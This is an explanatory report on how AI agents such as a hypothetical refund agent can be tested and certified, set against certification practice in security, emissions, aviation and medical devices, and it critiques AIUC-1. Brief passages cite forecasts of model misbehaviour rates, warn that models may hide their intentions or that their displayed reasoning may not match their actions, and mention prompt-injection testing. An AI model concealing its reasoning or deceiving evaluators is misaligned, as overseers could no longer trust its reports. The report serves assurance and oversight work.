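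The guarantee is also an average over all the test sets an evaluator might have drawn, while a certificate rests on one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives guarantees for a single test set and shows how much a large weight can weaken a bound. In one of its examples, the largest weight is 21, and any bound that scales with that weight effectively divides the number of data points by 21. For the refund agent's largest weight, 3.75, such a bound would effectively reduce the 5,000 tests to about 1,330.

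**Transportability.** *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) explains how to use the effect of an intervention in one population to estimate its effect in another. Suppose an experiment at another retailer found that requiring an employee's approval halved unauthorised refunds. To decide whether the result applies here, an analyst draws a diagram of what influences what and marks every place where the two retailers may differ. The analyst then applies fixed rules to the diagram to determine whether the effect can be calculated for this retailer and which measurements would be needed, before anyone collects data.

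If the retailers differ only in their mix of requests, reweighting is enough. If this retailer's employees approve payments more readily, the analyst also has to measure how often they do so. If the retailers differ in something nobody can measure, the effect may remain unknown. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that the procedure finds a formula whenever one exists. But the answer depends entirely on the diagram, because wherever the analyst leaves a place unmarked, they assume the retailers are alike there. Mukundan and colleagues therefore count knowledge of the field as part of the justification for transferring a result.

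### When nobody knows the distribution

All of these tools except transportability need some description of how often each request occurs in use. Mukundan and colleagues object that evidence may not be able to support such a description for open-ended conversation. Assigning probabilities to all possible messages doesn't show that future customers will follow them. What a person writes next depends on the system's last reply, the interface and the person's own choices, and past conversations alone aren't enough to predict how these will combine. The researchers conclude that an average test score has no defensible meaning as a guarantee when nobody can justify the assumptions behind it.

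For example, if a new version of the refund agent asks every customer with a complaint for a photograph, messages with documents will rise above 15% of the workload, and the retailer's profile will no longer match it. Customers may also learn that a certain story gets refunds approved and start using it.

However, Williams and colleagues' forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of conversation instead of one did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But a high correlation is easier to achieve when some misbehaviours are far more common than others, and for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change. The results support making forecasts and checking them after release, but not using them as guarantees in advance.

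Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution of inputs. The refund agent probably has one for customers' first messages, which the retailer can sample from its records, but this is less clear for the rest of a long conversation. A general office assistant probably doesn't have one.

A certifier who doubts the profile can still report a failure rate for each kind of request and leave the weighting to the buyer. A retailer whose workload is 20% routine queries, 10% disputes and 70% documents would calculate an overall failure rate of 3.62% from the same tests. For any mix of the three tested kinds, the overall rate can't exceed the highest of their rates, which the evaluator estimates at 5%. This limit doesn't require knowing the mix, but it still assumes that each kind of request fails as often in the buyer's workload as it did in the tests.

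### Bridge assumptions in a safety case

Where weighting fails, the retailer needs a different bridge assumption. More analysis of the same results can't replace it, because the safe and unsafe agents in Liu's proof produce the same results. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) lists several things that could help, including new measurements, evidence from inside the model and assumptions about how the system works. Liu's possible bridges are similar: wider tests, structural restrictions and trusted evidence other than behaviour.

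Engineers record such assumptions in a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. It also reports that most safety cases for the most advanced AI models consider dangerous abilities apart from any particular deployment, whereas the retailer needs a safety case for its own deployment.

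*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, recommends that the case also identify assumptions shared by several pieces of evidence, and the changes that would require a new assessment. Evidence that looks independent can fail together if it rests on the same assumption. A case for the refund agent might record five bridge assumptions as follows.

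| Bridge | Assumption in the case | Evidence | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider test coverage | New scenarios resemble the messages that customers send in other languages | A random sample of last year's messages | A live failure rate well outside the range from the tests |
| Built-in restriction | The agent can't pay refunds in conversations in other languages | The tool's code, the agent's credentials and tests of the language detector | A refund that the agent paid in such a conversation |
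| Inside the model | The model applies the refund policy in the same way in every language | An internal signal that predicts its decisions in English and Polish | Wrong decisions in Polish while the signal looks normal |
| Past use | The previous version's record applies to this version | A year of checked refunds and a list of changes since | A changed model, or failures that the old version did not make |
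| Similarity | The agent fails on fewer than 20% of messages in other languages | Its results in English and research on similar models | A higher failure rate in a sample of those messages |

Wider test coverage is the most direct of these methods because it replaces an assumption about untested messages with a measured failure rate. It still leaves a smaller assumption about the messages that remain untested. For example, the evaluator may add tests in Spanish, Polish and Arabic, but a customer may write in Turkish.

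A built-in restriction can limit the failure rate without anyone having to predict how the model will behave. Suppose the retailer's software detects messages in other languages and passes them to employees. If the detector misses 2% of them, the agent handles 100 such messages a month. Even if it fails on all of them, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The range for that rate shrinks from 1.01–6.01% to 1.01–1.11%, but employees have to handle about 4,900 conversations a month. A restriction like this works only if every route to a payment passes through the check, as *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) emphasises. A second tool or a forgotten password that let the agent bypass the check would defeat the restriction.

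Evidence from inside the model could distinguish two agents that behave identically in English. For most certifiers, though, it is the weakest of the five in practice, because they can't see inside a commercial model and have no established way to show that a signal means the same thing in untested conditions. The model's written reasoning is easier to read but may add little. In one comparison, Williams and colleagues' estimates of misaligned behaviour were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

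An argument from past use requires that neither the system nor its use has changed in a way that matters. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions during those periods may explain part of this. A yearly average could therefore hide a bad month, so the safety case should give monthly rates and the date of every change.

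People most readily assume that performance will be similar under untested conditions, but there is some reason for caution. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that differences between models' training data and users' later prompts were correlated with worse performance. Such a correlation can't be used to calculate a particular agent's failure rate in Polish.

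The retailer may not need a strong similarity assumption, though. If the agent fails on messages in other languages as often as it does across the tested kinds combined, the overall rate is 1.06%. If it fails three times as often, the overall rate is only about 1.17%. The agent would have to fail on about 20% of these messages before the overall estimate doubled. A safety case that assumes only a rate below 20% is much easier to defend than one that assumes equal performance. Testing 14 randomly chosen messages in other languages without a failure would be enough to support that assumption at 95% confidence.

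These assumptions can still be wrong after they are written down. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They also acknowledge that a review of the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft showed how safety cases can become a paper exercise. The last column of the table offers some protection against this, as long as somebody is responsible for looking for the observations it lists and has the authority to switch off the refund tool when they appear.

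## How certifiers in other industries state the conditions of a claim

Certifiers of firewalls, cars, aircraft and medical devices have spent decades writing down such assumptions and deciding who is responsible for them. Most of their methods suit products whose conditions of use an engineer can list or measure, so the refund agent's certifier can borrow some methods more easily than others.

### One product in one configuration

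Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of how these evaluations go wrong.

Before testing starts, the vendor writes a *security target*, which lists the security requirements and defines what the laboratory will examine, called the *target of evaluation*. This may be a whole product or a single component, and under Common Criteria (2022) nobody should present the evaluation of a component as an evaluation of the whole product. The vendor's guidance then limits the settings. An operating system might allow many kinds of user and network connection, while the guidance for the evaluated version permits only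 one configuration, or a few that do not differ in ways that affect security.

The certificate covers the *evaluated configuration* of one exact version. According to the CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, even an update from version 1.0 to 1.0.1 takes the product outside its certificate, although a process called assurance continuity exists for such changes. By default, a certificate is valid for five years. The CCRA's *Certificate Validity* (2021), a procedure agreed by the countries that recognise the certificates, describes this period as administrative. A five-year certificate does not mean that the product will resist attacks for that long.

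The customer's administrators have to put the product in its evaluated configuration and keep it there, but nothing enforces this. Patel, a former evaluator, points out that when an administrator changes a setting to support an old device, no warning appears and nobody revokes the certificate. Many administrators may never set up the evaluated configuration at all, because vendors often describe it in a separate supplement that few people read. On some devices, a restart undoes a required setting. Patel's evidence comes from published records and from experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, so it shows how these failures happen but not how often.

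When a certificate names an exact version and the vendor fixes a security flaw, customers must either install the fix and leave the certified version or keep running software with a known weakness. Finding out which certificates a new flaw affects also takes a lot of work. *sec-certs* (2023) describes a tool that matches a public database of vulnerabilities to certified products. Its developers built it partly because the certification records are unstructured.

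### Assumptions about the surroundings

In Common Criteria, everything outside the boundary is the *operational environment*. The security target lists assumptions about it, for example that users will not write down their passwords or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Evaluators treat these assumptions as true, and the standard says "they are not tested in any way". If one is false, the product may not be able to provide all its security functions. Customers can check the assumptions by other means. For an assumption that administrators are not malicious, the standard suggests adding penalties to the administrators' contracts.

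Microsoft heavily promoted the security certificate for Windows 2000 that it announced in October 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The certificate was at the fourth of the Common Criteria's seven levels of thoroughness. But its requirements came from a ready-made profile that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, as quoted in METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*. These conditions excluded any company that expected determined attackers.

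The same profile described the risk in its environment as "moderate". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called the word very unfortunate and attributed it to a kind of grade inflation, in which people in the field modestly exaggerated what each level achieved because they feared customers would think real assurance impossibly difficult.

A certificate may also rest on an assumption about the attacker. Patel explains that many current evaluations consider only an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Even resistance to such an attacker can be hard to test well. Researchers defeated one certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

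Vendors can also assign security functions to the environment. A security target may declare that the customer's user directory handles logins, and the laboratory then assumes that logins work instead of testing them. Each such choice may be reasonable, but Patel warns that enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance. The standard also treats outside suppliers' components as part of the environment, and assumes they work as intended, when no evidence is available for evaluating them.

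This last rule would be dangerous for AI agents. Many vendors buy the language model from another company and can't supply evidence about its design. If the refund agent's vendor placed the model in the environment, the certifier would evaluate everything except the part most likely to make a mistake. But Common Criteria also forbids assumptions about how the target behaves, so if the model were part of the target, the vendor could not assume that the model follows its instructions.

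### Tested environments and affirmed ones

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and generates keys. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme that validates them. Each certificate names the version of the module and the environments in which a laboratory tested it, including the operating system and the processor.

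Customers often want to run a cryptographic module in an environment where it wasn't tested. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) allows a vendor to *affirm* that a software module works in such an environment if the source code doesn't change and the operating system is compatible with a tested one. The vendor then bears full responsibility. Users may also move a module to a compatible system, but they may not modify it. In either case, the programme "makes no statement as to the correct operation of the module" in the new environment, or about the strength of the keys it generates there.

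A module can therefore remain compliant after a move even though the programme no longer vouches for it. A buyer who asks only whether the module complies with FIPS 140-3 will be told that it does. wolfSSL, which sells encryption software and so has a commercial interest, accepts that affirmation may be enough for some users but argues that relying on it could damage trust in the programme.

Even so, the refund agent's certificate could use the same distinction. It might list English as tested, Spanish as affirmed by the vendor, and other languages as enabled at the retailer's own risk. The retailer would then know that no independent party had tested Spanish and that the vendor had accepted responsibility for it.

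The manual also specifies how much to retest when hardware differs. If two devices have hard drives of different capacities, the laboratory needs only to analyse the difference and confirm that both devices exist. A different type of flash memory requires a small selection of tests. Replacing a hard drive with a solid-state drive, or changing the main processor, requires the complete set of tests for modified devices.

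Engineers can write such rules because they know which security functions depend on which parts. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model, where a reworded instruction might affect any answer. Until someone does, the refund agent's certifier should treat a new model like a new processor and rerun every test.

The programme also treats outdated certificates differently from revoked ones. When a certificate expires or relies on an outdated algorithm, the programme moves it to a *historical* list, and each government agency may decide whether to keep using the module. If someone discovers a serious flaw, or false information in the application, the programme can *revoke* the certificate, and nobody may cite it as proof of compliance. NIST also marks some certificates as *interim* because it reviewed their applications only for completeness, and these certificates last two years instead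 of five.

### Duties for the customer

SOC 2 is an audit report on a company that provides services to other businesses, such as an online software vendor. Accountants prepare it under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor's management describes the system, and the auditor gives an opinion on that description and on the vendor's controls, such as rules about who may change live software. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a stated period, often six or twelve months.

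Some of the vendor's controls work only if customers do their part, for instance by closing the accounts of employees who leave. The report lists these customer responsibilities as *complementary user entity controls*, and the auditor assumes, without checking, that customers carried them out throughout the period. A report can also leave out the controls of the vendor's suppliers, such as the company that hosts its servers, in which case the auditor assumes that those controls work.

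If the retailer neglects its listed responsibilities, the report remains in force, but its conclusion no longer applies to the retailer. A purchasing department that files the report without reading the list won't notice. Another weakness is that security is the only subject every SOC 2 report covers. The vendor chooses whether to include others, such as whether the system processes transactions correctly. A report that covers only security may show that an agent has excellent access controls, but it doesn't show whether the agent pays the right people.

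The stated period is probably the most useful feature for certifying an agent. Suppose reviewers sample disputed refunds from January to June and report how many were unauthorised. Those conversations have already happened, so nobody has to predict what customers will write, but the result gives no direct evidence about July. SOC 2 vendors often cover the time since the audit with an unaudited letter stating that nothing important has changed.

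### Numerical limits and margins

The rules for European road-emission tests define a valid trip numerically. It must last 90 to 120 minutes and divide its distance roughly equally between urban, rural and motorway driving. The rules also limit speed, climbing and how sharply the driver accelerates.

The Euro 6e rules, which began to apply to new types of car in September 2023, define two sets of temperature and altitude conditions for test trips. *Moderate* conditions run from 0 to 35°C and up to 700 metres above sea level. *Extended* conditions widen this to −7 to 38°C and up to 1,300 metres. For any part of a trip in extended conditions, the tester divides the measured pollution by 1.6. A trip that goes beyond the extended conditions is invalid.

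The *conformity factor* is a separate allowance that multiplies the laboratory limit to give the road limit. A diesel car may emit 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory. When the road limit became binding in 2017, the factor was 2.1, so the car could emit 168 mg. Regulators later reduced the factor to 1.43, and Euro 6e reduced it to 1.10, or 88 mg. The remaining margin allows for the lower accuracy of portable instruments. Both allowances apply to the same trip, so, leaving aside other corrections, a car that emits 140 mg throughout a trip at −5°C has a corrected result of 87.5 mg and passes the 88 mg limit.

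Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the early factors, and in 2018 the EU's General Court held that the European Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by the legislature. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, and it did not decide whether the Commission had that power.

The boundaries apply only to the test. An owner may still drive over a mountain pass at −15°C, and the carmaker may not switch off the emission controls there. In July 2022 the Court of Justice ruled against software that kept cars within the legal emissions limit only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres, because ordinary European driving often falls outside that range. But the approval test provides no evidence about very cold trips, so a buyer in northern Finland learns little from it about emissions in January.

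The Euro 7 regulation starts to replace these rules for new types of car on 29 November 2026. It keeps the 80 mg limit for diesel cars and requires cars to comply for longer, up to ten years or 200,000 kilometres.

An aircraft's *type certificate data sheet* records its approved design and main operating limitations. For the Cessna 172S, a four-seat light aircraft, these include a maximum weight of 2,550 pounds and a never-exceed speed of 163 knots. The flight manual adds others, such as a ban on flying into known icing. American pilots must obey these limitations by law.

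Under the American design rules for light aircraft of this kind, the never-exceed speed could be at most 90% of the dive speed that engineers had designed the aircraft for. The pilot's limit is therefore inside the range that the engineers examined, whereas the conformity factor in the emission rules lets a car emit more than its laboratory limit.

Operating limitations don't cover every condition that safety depends on. In 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on how Boeing had assessed an automatic system that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond promptly if the system acted wrongly. Its simulator tests reproduced the unwanted movement but not the many alerts that accompanied it in the real failures. An evaluator who tests the refund agent's human approvals one at a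 time, with an attentive employee, could make a similar mistake.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is extending operating limits to machine learning. In a 2024 concept paper, it asks applicants to define an operational design domain for each machine-learning component and to monitor whether the inputs stay inside it. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

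### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices for particular *indications for use*, which state the condition the device diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Its indications cover adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with this damage, and they require pictures taken with the Topcon NW400 camera. Pictures from another camera are outside the indications even if they look the same to a doctor.

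The manufacturer may market the device only for its indications, but American doctors may generally use an approved device for other purposes if they judge that it will help a patient. This can benefit patients who were not in any trial. It also means that the indications describe where the evidence applies but do not limit doctors to those conditions.

Software makers also want to improve their products after approval, and a significant change would normally need a new application. Congress gave the FDA explicit power in 2022 to approve a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

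- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

For example, the maker of an eye-screening device could plan to support a second camera. The protocol might require the maker to photograph the same patients with both cameras and show that accuracy falls by no more than a stated amount. The plan authorises the maker to release the change without a new application only if the device passes this test.

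The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA wants them to be few and specific enough to review in advance. A plan is therefore little help with a problem nobody foresaw. The plan also depends on the maker following the protocol honestly, since the FDA doesn't examine each result before release.

### What carries over to language

The table applies six of these methods to the refund agent. Most work for some of its conditions and fail for others.

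| Method | Example for the refund agent | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Named configuration | One model version, one set of instructions, two tools | Wherever the model's provider identifies every version and announces changes |
| Environmental assumption | The order database is accurate | Only where someone can check it |
| Customer duty | The retailer updates the agent's instructions on the day its refund policy changes | Where a named person does it and leaves a record |
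| Numerical boundary | $200 per refund, 20 messages per conversation | For amounts and counts, but not for meaning |
| Margin | A live failure rate up to 1.5 times the tested rate | For measured failure rates |
| Pre-approved change | Refunds in Polish after a specified test | For narrow changes |

A named configuration may be easier to enforce for an agent than for a firewall. Patel wants devices to have a command that shows administrators whether a device is still in its evaluated configuration. The retailer's software could run such a check before every payment, comparing the model version, instructions and permissions with those on the certificate, and block the refund tool if any differ. The check could not cover order records and customers' messages, because they change constantly.

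Certifiers should be more careful with assumptions about customers. Common Criteria would allow "Customers will not try to deceive the agent" as an environmental assumption, but it resembles the Windows 2000 profile's assumption that users were friendly. Anyone can write to the retailer, and some people will lie to get money, so the certifier should test how the agent handles dishonest customers.

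Numerical boundaries are the hardest to transfer to AI systems because a conversation has no measurement comparable to temperature. An evaluator can count the messages in a conversation or calculate how far its embedding lies from those in the tests, but such a number makes a good boundary only if failures become more likely as it rises. Dividing by 1.6 makes sense for cars because cold weather and altitude affect engines measurably. For the refund agent, a short, familiar message such as "it arrived broken" could be harder to judge than a long one about three orders.

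A margin like the one used for aircraft has a similar problem, because software lacks the continuity that Littlewood and Strigini described. Testing the agent in 25-message conversations can reveal failures, but passing those tests doesn't show that conversations within the 20-message limit are safe.

The conformity factor transfers better because it applies to a measured result. The agent failed on 1% of disputed refunds in the tests, so a certificate with a factor of 1.5 would allow a failure rate of 1.5% in use, or 300 unauthorised payments a month. The factor is a limit the vendor accepts, not a forecast, because gaps between tests and use vary so much. The certificate would also need a rule for sampling error. If reviewers found 15 unauthorised payments in 1,000 disputed refunds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.8% to 2.5%.

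A change plan could let the retailer add Polish without a whole new assessment. It might require 200 new scenarios, drawn at random from Polish customers' messages, with no more than four unauthorised refunds. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such messages was below 5%. Replacing the model, however, can alter the agent's answers in every language. The certifier could still approve a procedure for this in advance, but it would have to repeat the full evaluation, so the retailer would save time only on paperwork.

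## How AI certificates and rules state their conditions today

Certifiers and lawmakers have begun to apply some of these older methods to AI. They name products, set expiry dates and list the changes that require a new assessment. But a certificate can cover either an organisation's procedures or a particular agent, and a retailer buying the refund agent would learn very different things from each.

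### Certifying an organisation or an agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an *AI management system*, the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the American accounting firm Sensiba, explains that the organisation defines this system itself when it sets the scope of the audit. The retailer could earn the certificate largely by assessing the risks of its AI systems, making named people responsible for them and reviewing the results. Its agent could still pay the 1,010 unauthorised refunds a month estimated earlier. The auditor would check whether the retailer had a sound procedure for noticing and dealing with such a problem, but would not judge whether 1,010 was too many.

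AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, applies to identified agents. The July 2026 release, which AIUC attached to its submission to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. One requires safeguards against tool calls that carry out unauthorised actions, and another requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months. Both apply directly to an agent that pays refunds.

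### How a vendor earns an AIUC-1 certificate

The AIUC-1 certification process has five main steps. It usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the first auditor AIUC authorised.

1. The vendor and the auditor define which product or agent the assessment covers. A vendor with several agents typically starts with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, then help the vendor fill the gaps.
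3. AIUC tests the agent for invented facts, leaked data, harmful answers, unsafe tool calls and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and writes a report. Sensiba (2026), announcing its own accreditation, lists production code, configuration and logs among the things auditors review.
5. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

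AIUC then repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the vendor is reassessed every year. The tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman (2026).

Scoping also determines which requirements apply, because they depend on the agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment. AIUC lists some requirements as optional, including flagging risky outputs for human review and letting people intervene while the agent is working. Human approval of sensitive tool calls is also only a supplementary control. A buyer therefore can't infer from the certificate alone that an employee approves the refund agent's larger payments.

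None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate or requires the tests to match the mix of requests the system gets in real use. The vendor draws up its own list of risks, and the testers base the scope of several tests on that list. If the refund agent's vendor didn't think of messages in Polish, the testers could leave them out and still meet the requirements. In AIUC's hypothetical refund case, the auditor's report records the acceptance criteria, the findings and the remaining risk, so a buyer would have to read that report to find the results.

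The vendor also documents which changes to the agent need formal approval, and has to test those changes itself before release. AIUC's next test may be nearly three months away. Suppose the vendor replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, and its own tests fail to detect that the new model wrongly pays 3% of disputed refunds, up from 1%. The agent could make about 1,200 additional unauthorised payments before AIUC tests it again.

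### What vendors announce

UiPath, which sells business-automation software, announced that its certification "validates that UiPath's AI agents operate safely and securely in real-world business environments". The certification was based on an audit of policies and safeguards and on tests across more than 2,000 risk scenarios. UiPath names three of the products tested, but gives no versions, languages, customer settings or failure rates.

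If the evaluators had split the 2,000 scenarios evenly among the three products and the five kinds of failure in AIUC's tests, each product would have had about 133 trials of each kind. Even if those trials were random, independent and free of failures, the 95% upper bound on each failure rate would be about 2.2%. As with other tests that target particular risks, the result couldn't be used as a failure rate for ordinary work.

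Other public descriptions are just as broad. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, quotes AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani saying that auditors can now certify that agents are "safe to deploy for enterprises, at scale". BSI, the British standards body, says on its sales page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that the certification helps organisations demonstrate that their agents are safe, secure and reliable enough for real enterprise deployment.

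Eleven weeks after Fieldguide's announcement, AIUC was much more careful in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It wrote that provider-level certificates and similar documents can inform a buyer's checks, but do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. Whether an AIUC-1 certificate is provider-level depends on whose configuration AIUC tested. If AIUC tested a product in the vendor's own set-up, a customer who connects it to a different payment system has a configuration that nobody has assessed.

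The auditor's report may define a certificate's scope precisely, but announcements tend to emphasize being first in a category. UiPath was the first certified enterprise automation platform, and Fieldguide was the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work. BlackLine said in November that it was the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A buyer can learn from these claims who else in the category holds a certificate, but not the conditions of the tests.

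*AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from Fin, which makes AI customer-service agents, is more helpful because it lists failures, including tool calls that make unauthorised changes, leaks between customers' conversations and weak procedures for passing a case to a person. A retailer could compare that list with its own worries about refunds.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that if the scope is described only as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses. Because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, he would also ask for the results of the latest quarterly test.

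Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also recommends a close look at the safety and society requirements, which he thinks documents alone can satisfy. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that the safety requirements do need adversarial testing. The July 2026 text partly supports both. The society requirements let a vendor "implement or document" its guardrails, but three of the safety requirements call for outside tests at least every three months.

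### AIUC's assurance record

In the same submission, AIUC recommended a document that would be much more useful to a buyer than these announcements. The *assurance record* for a deployment would identify:

- the configuration and the approved operating envelope, meaning the limits within which someone has authorised the system to work;
- the version of the assessment criteria;
- the date and scope of the tests;
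- open findings and conditions;
- monitoring duties and the events that would trigger a reassessment;
- the person accountable;
- the current status, such as approved, conditionally approved, restricted or suspended.

The refund agent's open findings would include the 10 unauthorised refunds in 200 document scenarios. Its status might be "conditionally approved", provided that employees handle messages in other languages until an evaluator has tested the agent on them. The retailer could act on these details immediately, but could do very little with the word "certified".

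The record wouldn't necessarily state the number of trials or the confidence level. AIUC's longer list of supporting evidence does include test methods, acceptance criteria, limitations and results, so a buyer would need both documents to judge how strong the claim is.

AIUC also recommends relying on records of what the agent did rather than on its written reasoning. These records would include the tools it called, the permissions it used, any human approvals and the consequences. A model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took, so a neat explanation of a refund is poor evidence that the agent checked the order date, and a log of the database query is better evidence.

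### Which changes are material

AIUC defines a *material change* as one "reasonably capable of altering" the risk, a control's effectiveness, the operating envelope or an earlier conclusion about the system. The table applies much of AIUC's list to the refund agent. The examples and the last column are illustrations.

| Kind of change | Example | Evidence that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model, provider or safety settings | The vendor installs a newer model | All test results |
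| Instructions, policies or guardrails | The retailer shortens its return window | Results for refund decisions |
| Data sources or the mix of live data | Messages with documents rise from 15% to 25% of requests | The overall failure rate |
| Permissions or approval thresholds | The refund limit rises from $200 to $500 | Tests near the limit and the estimate of possible losses |
| Memory, autonomy or delegation | The agent starts to keep notes between conversations | Tests that began with clean records |
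| Customers, geography or intended use | The retailer opens shops in Poland | The operational profile |
| Threats, incidents or new capabilities | Someone publishes a trick that works on the agent | Results of adversarial tests |

AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if someone can show which parts of the system a change doesn't affect. This is fairly easy when only the mix of requests changes. Suppose messages with documents rise to 25% of the workload, routine queries fall to 50%, and the agent fails on each kind as often as before. The evaluator can recalculate the contribution of the tested kinds, which rises from 1.01 to 1.50 percentage points, without running new tests. With a new model, nobody can show which results still hold, so the evaluator has to repeat all the tests.

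The list has no thresholds, so some of its entries are hard to apply. The mix of live data changes a little every week, and a retailer that treated each change as material would never stop reassessing. The certificate could instead set a threshold, such as requiring reassessment whenever messages with documents exceed 20% of a month's requests.

AIUC wrote this list for financial institutions. AIUC's standard requires the vendor to document which changes need formal approval, so a retailer that wants the list to apply should put it in the contract.

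### Who writes the standard, tests the agent and sells the insurance

Zeltser objects that vendors have too much control over AIUC-1 assessments. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit and which tools and data flows to include. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. (AIUC has since proposed a definition of "AI agent" for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, so it would have wording to use if it wanted to close that gap.)

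Zeltser is more worried about the number of roles AIUC holds. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the security writer Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser considers credit-rating agencies the closest precedent. They are paid by the companies they assess, and he notes that this helped push ratings too high before the 2008 crash.

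Some of the companies involved also have more than one role. UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to AIUC-1, so it helped shape the standard its products met. Fieldguide holds a certificate for its own agents and sells a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits. Neither fact shows that anyone lowered the standard, but a buyer would want to know both.

The help that AIUC gives vendors before testing them seems harder to defend. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, forbids such help. The relevant clauses appear in *F 456 Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006 April 2026* (2026), from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers. A certifier may not sell a client company-specific advice, and its work before the audit may serve only to determine the scope and whether the client is ready. AIUC-1 is a private scheme outside these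 rules. But if AIUC's staff help the refund agent's vendor write a policy on tool permissions, the certificate AIUC later issues will rest partly on its own advice.

The outside auditor provides some protection. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor that doesn't consult or advise, so it doesn't audit its own suggestions. But AIUC also accredits the auditor. It gave Sensiba full accreditation after observing it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. Observing an audit is a reasonable way to check the auditor's competence, but it can't make the auditor independent of AIUC.

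AIUC's founders reply, according to Zeltser, that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This argument has some force, but how much depends on AIUC's share of those losses. A company that pays claims from its own funds has far more to lose than one that mainly earns commission on another insurer's policies. Insurers also pay only for losses that someone notices and claims for, so the insurer would lose nothing if the refund agent disclosed a customer's address and nobody found out.

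AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it had a commercial interest and had therefore made recommendations that didn't favour any vendor. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1, because a kind of failure missing from AIUC's scenarios could go untested in every certified agent.

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose rules govern SOC 2 reports. They are offering an assurance certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. If the AICPA sets and enforces rules for the auditors, the partnership could answer part of Zeltser's criticism, but it alone wouldn't change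 who writes the test scenarios.

### The EU AI Act

AIUC-1 is voluntary, whereas the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties, most of them on providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The Act does not list handling a shop's refunds as high-risk, so the refund agent's vendor would probably not have these duties. The duties are still worth comparing with private certificates because the Act ties nearly all of them to stated conditions of use.

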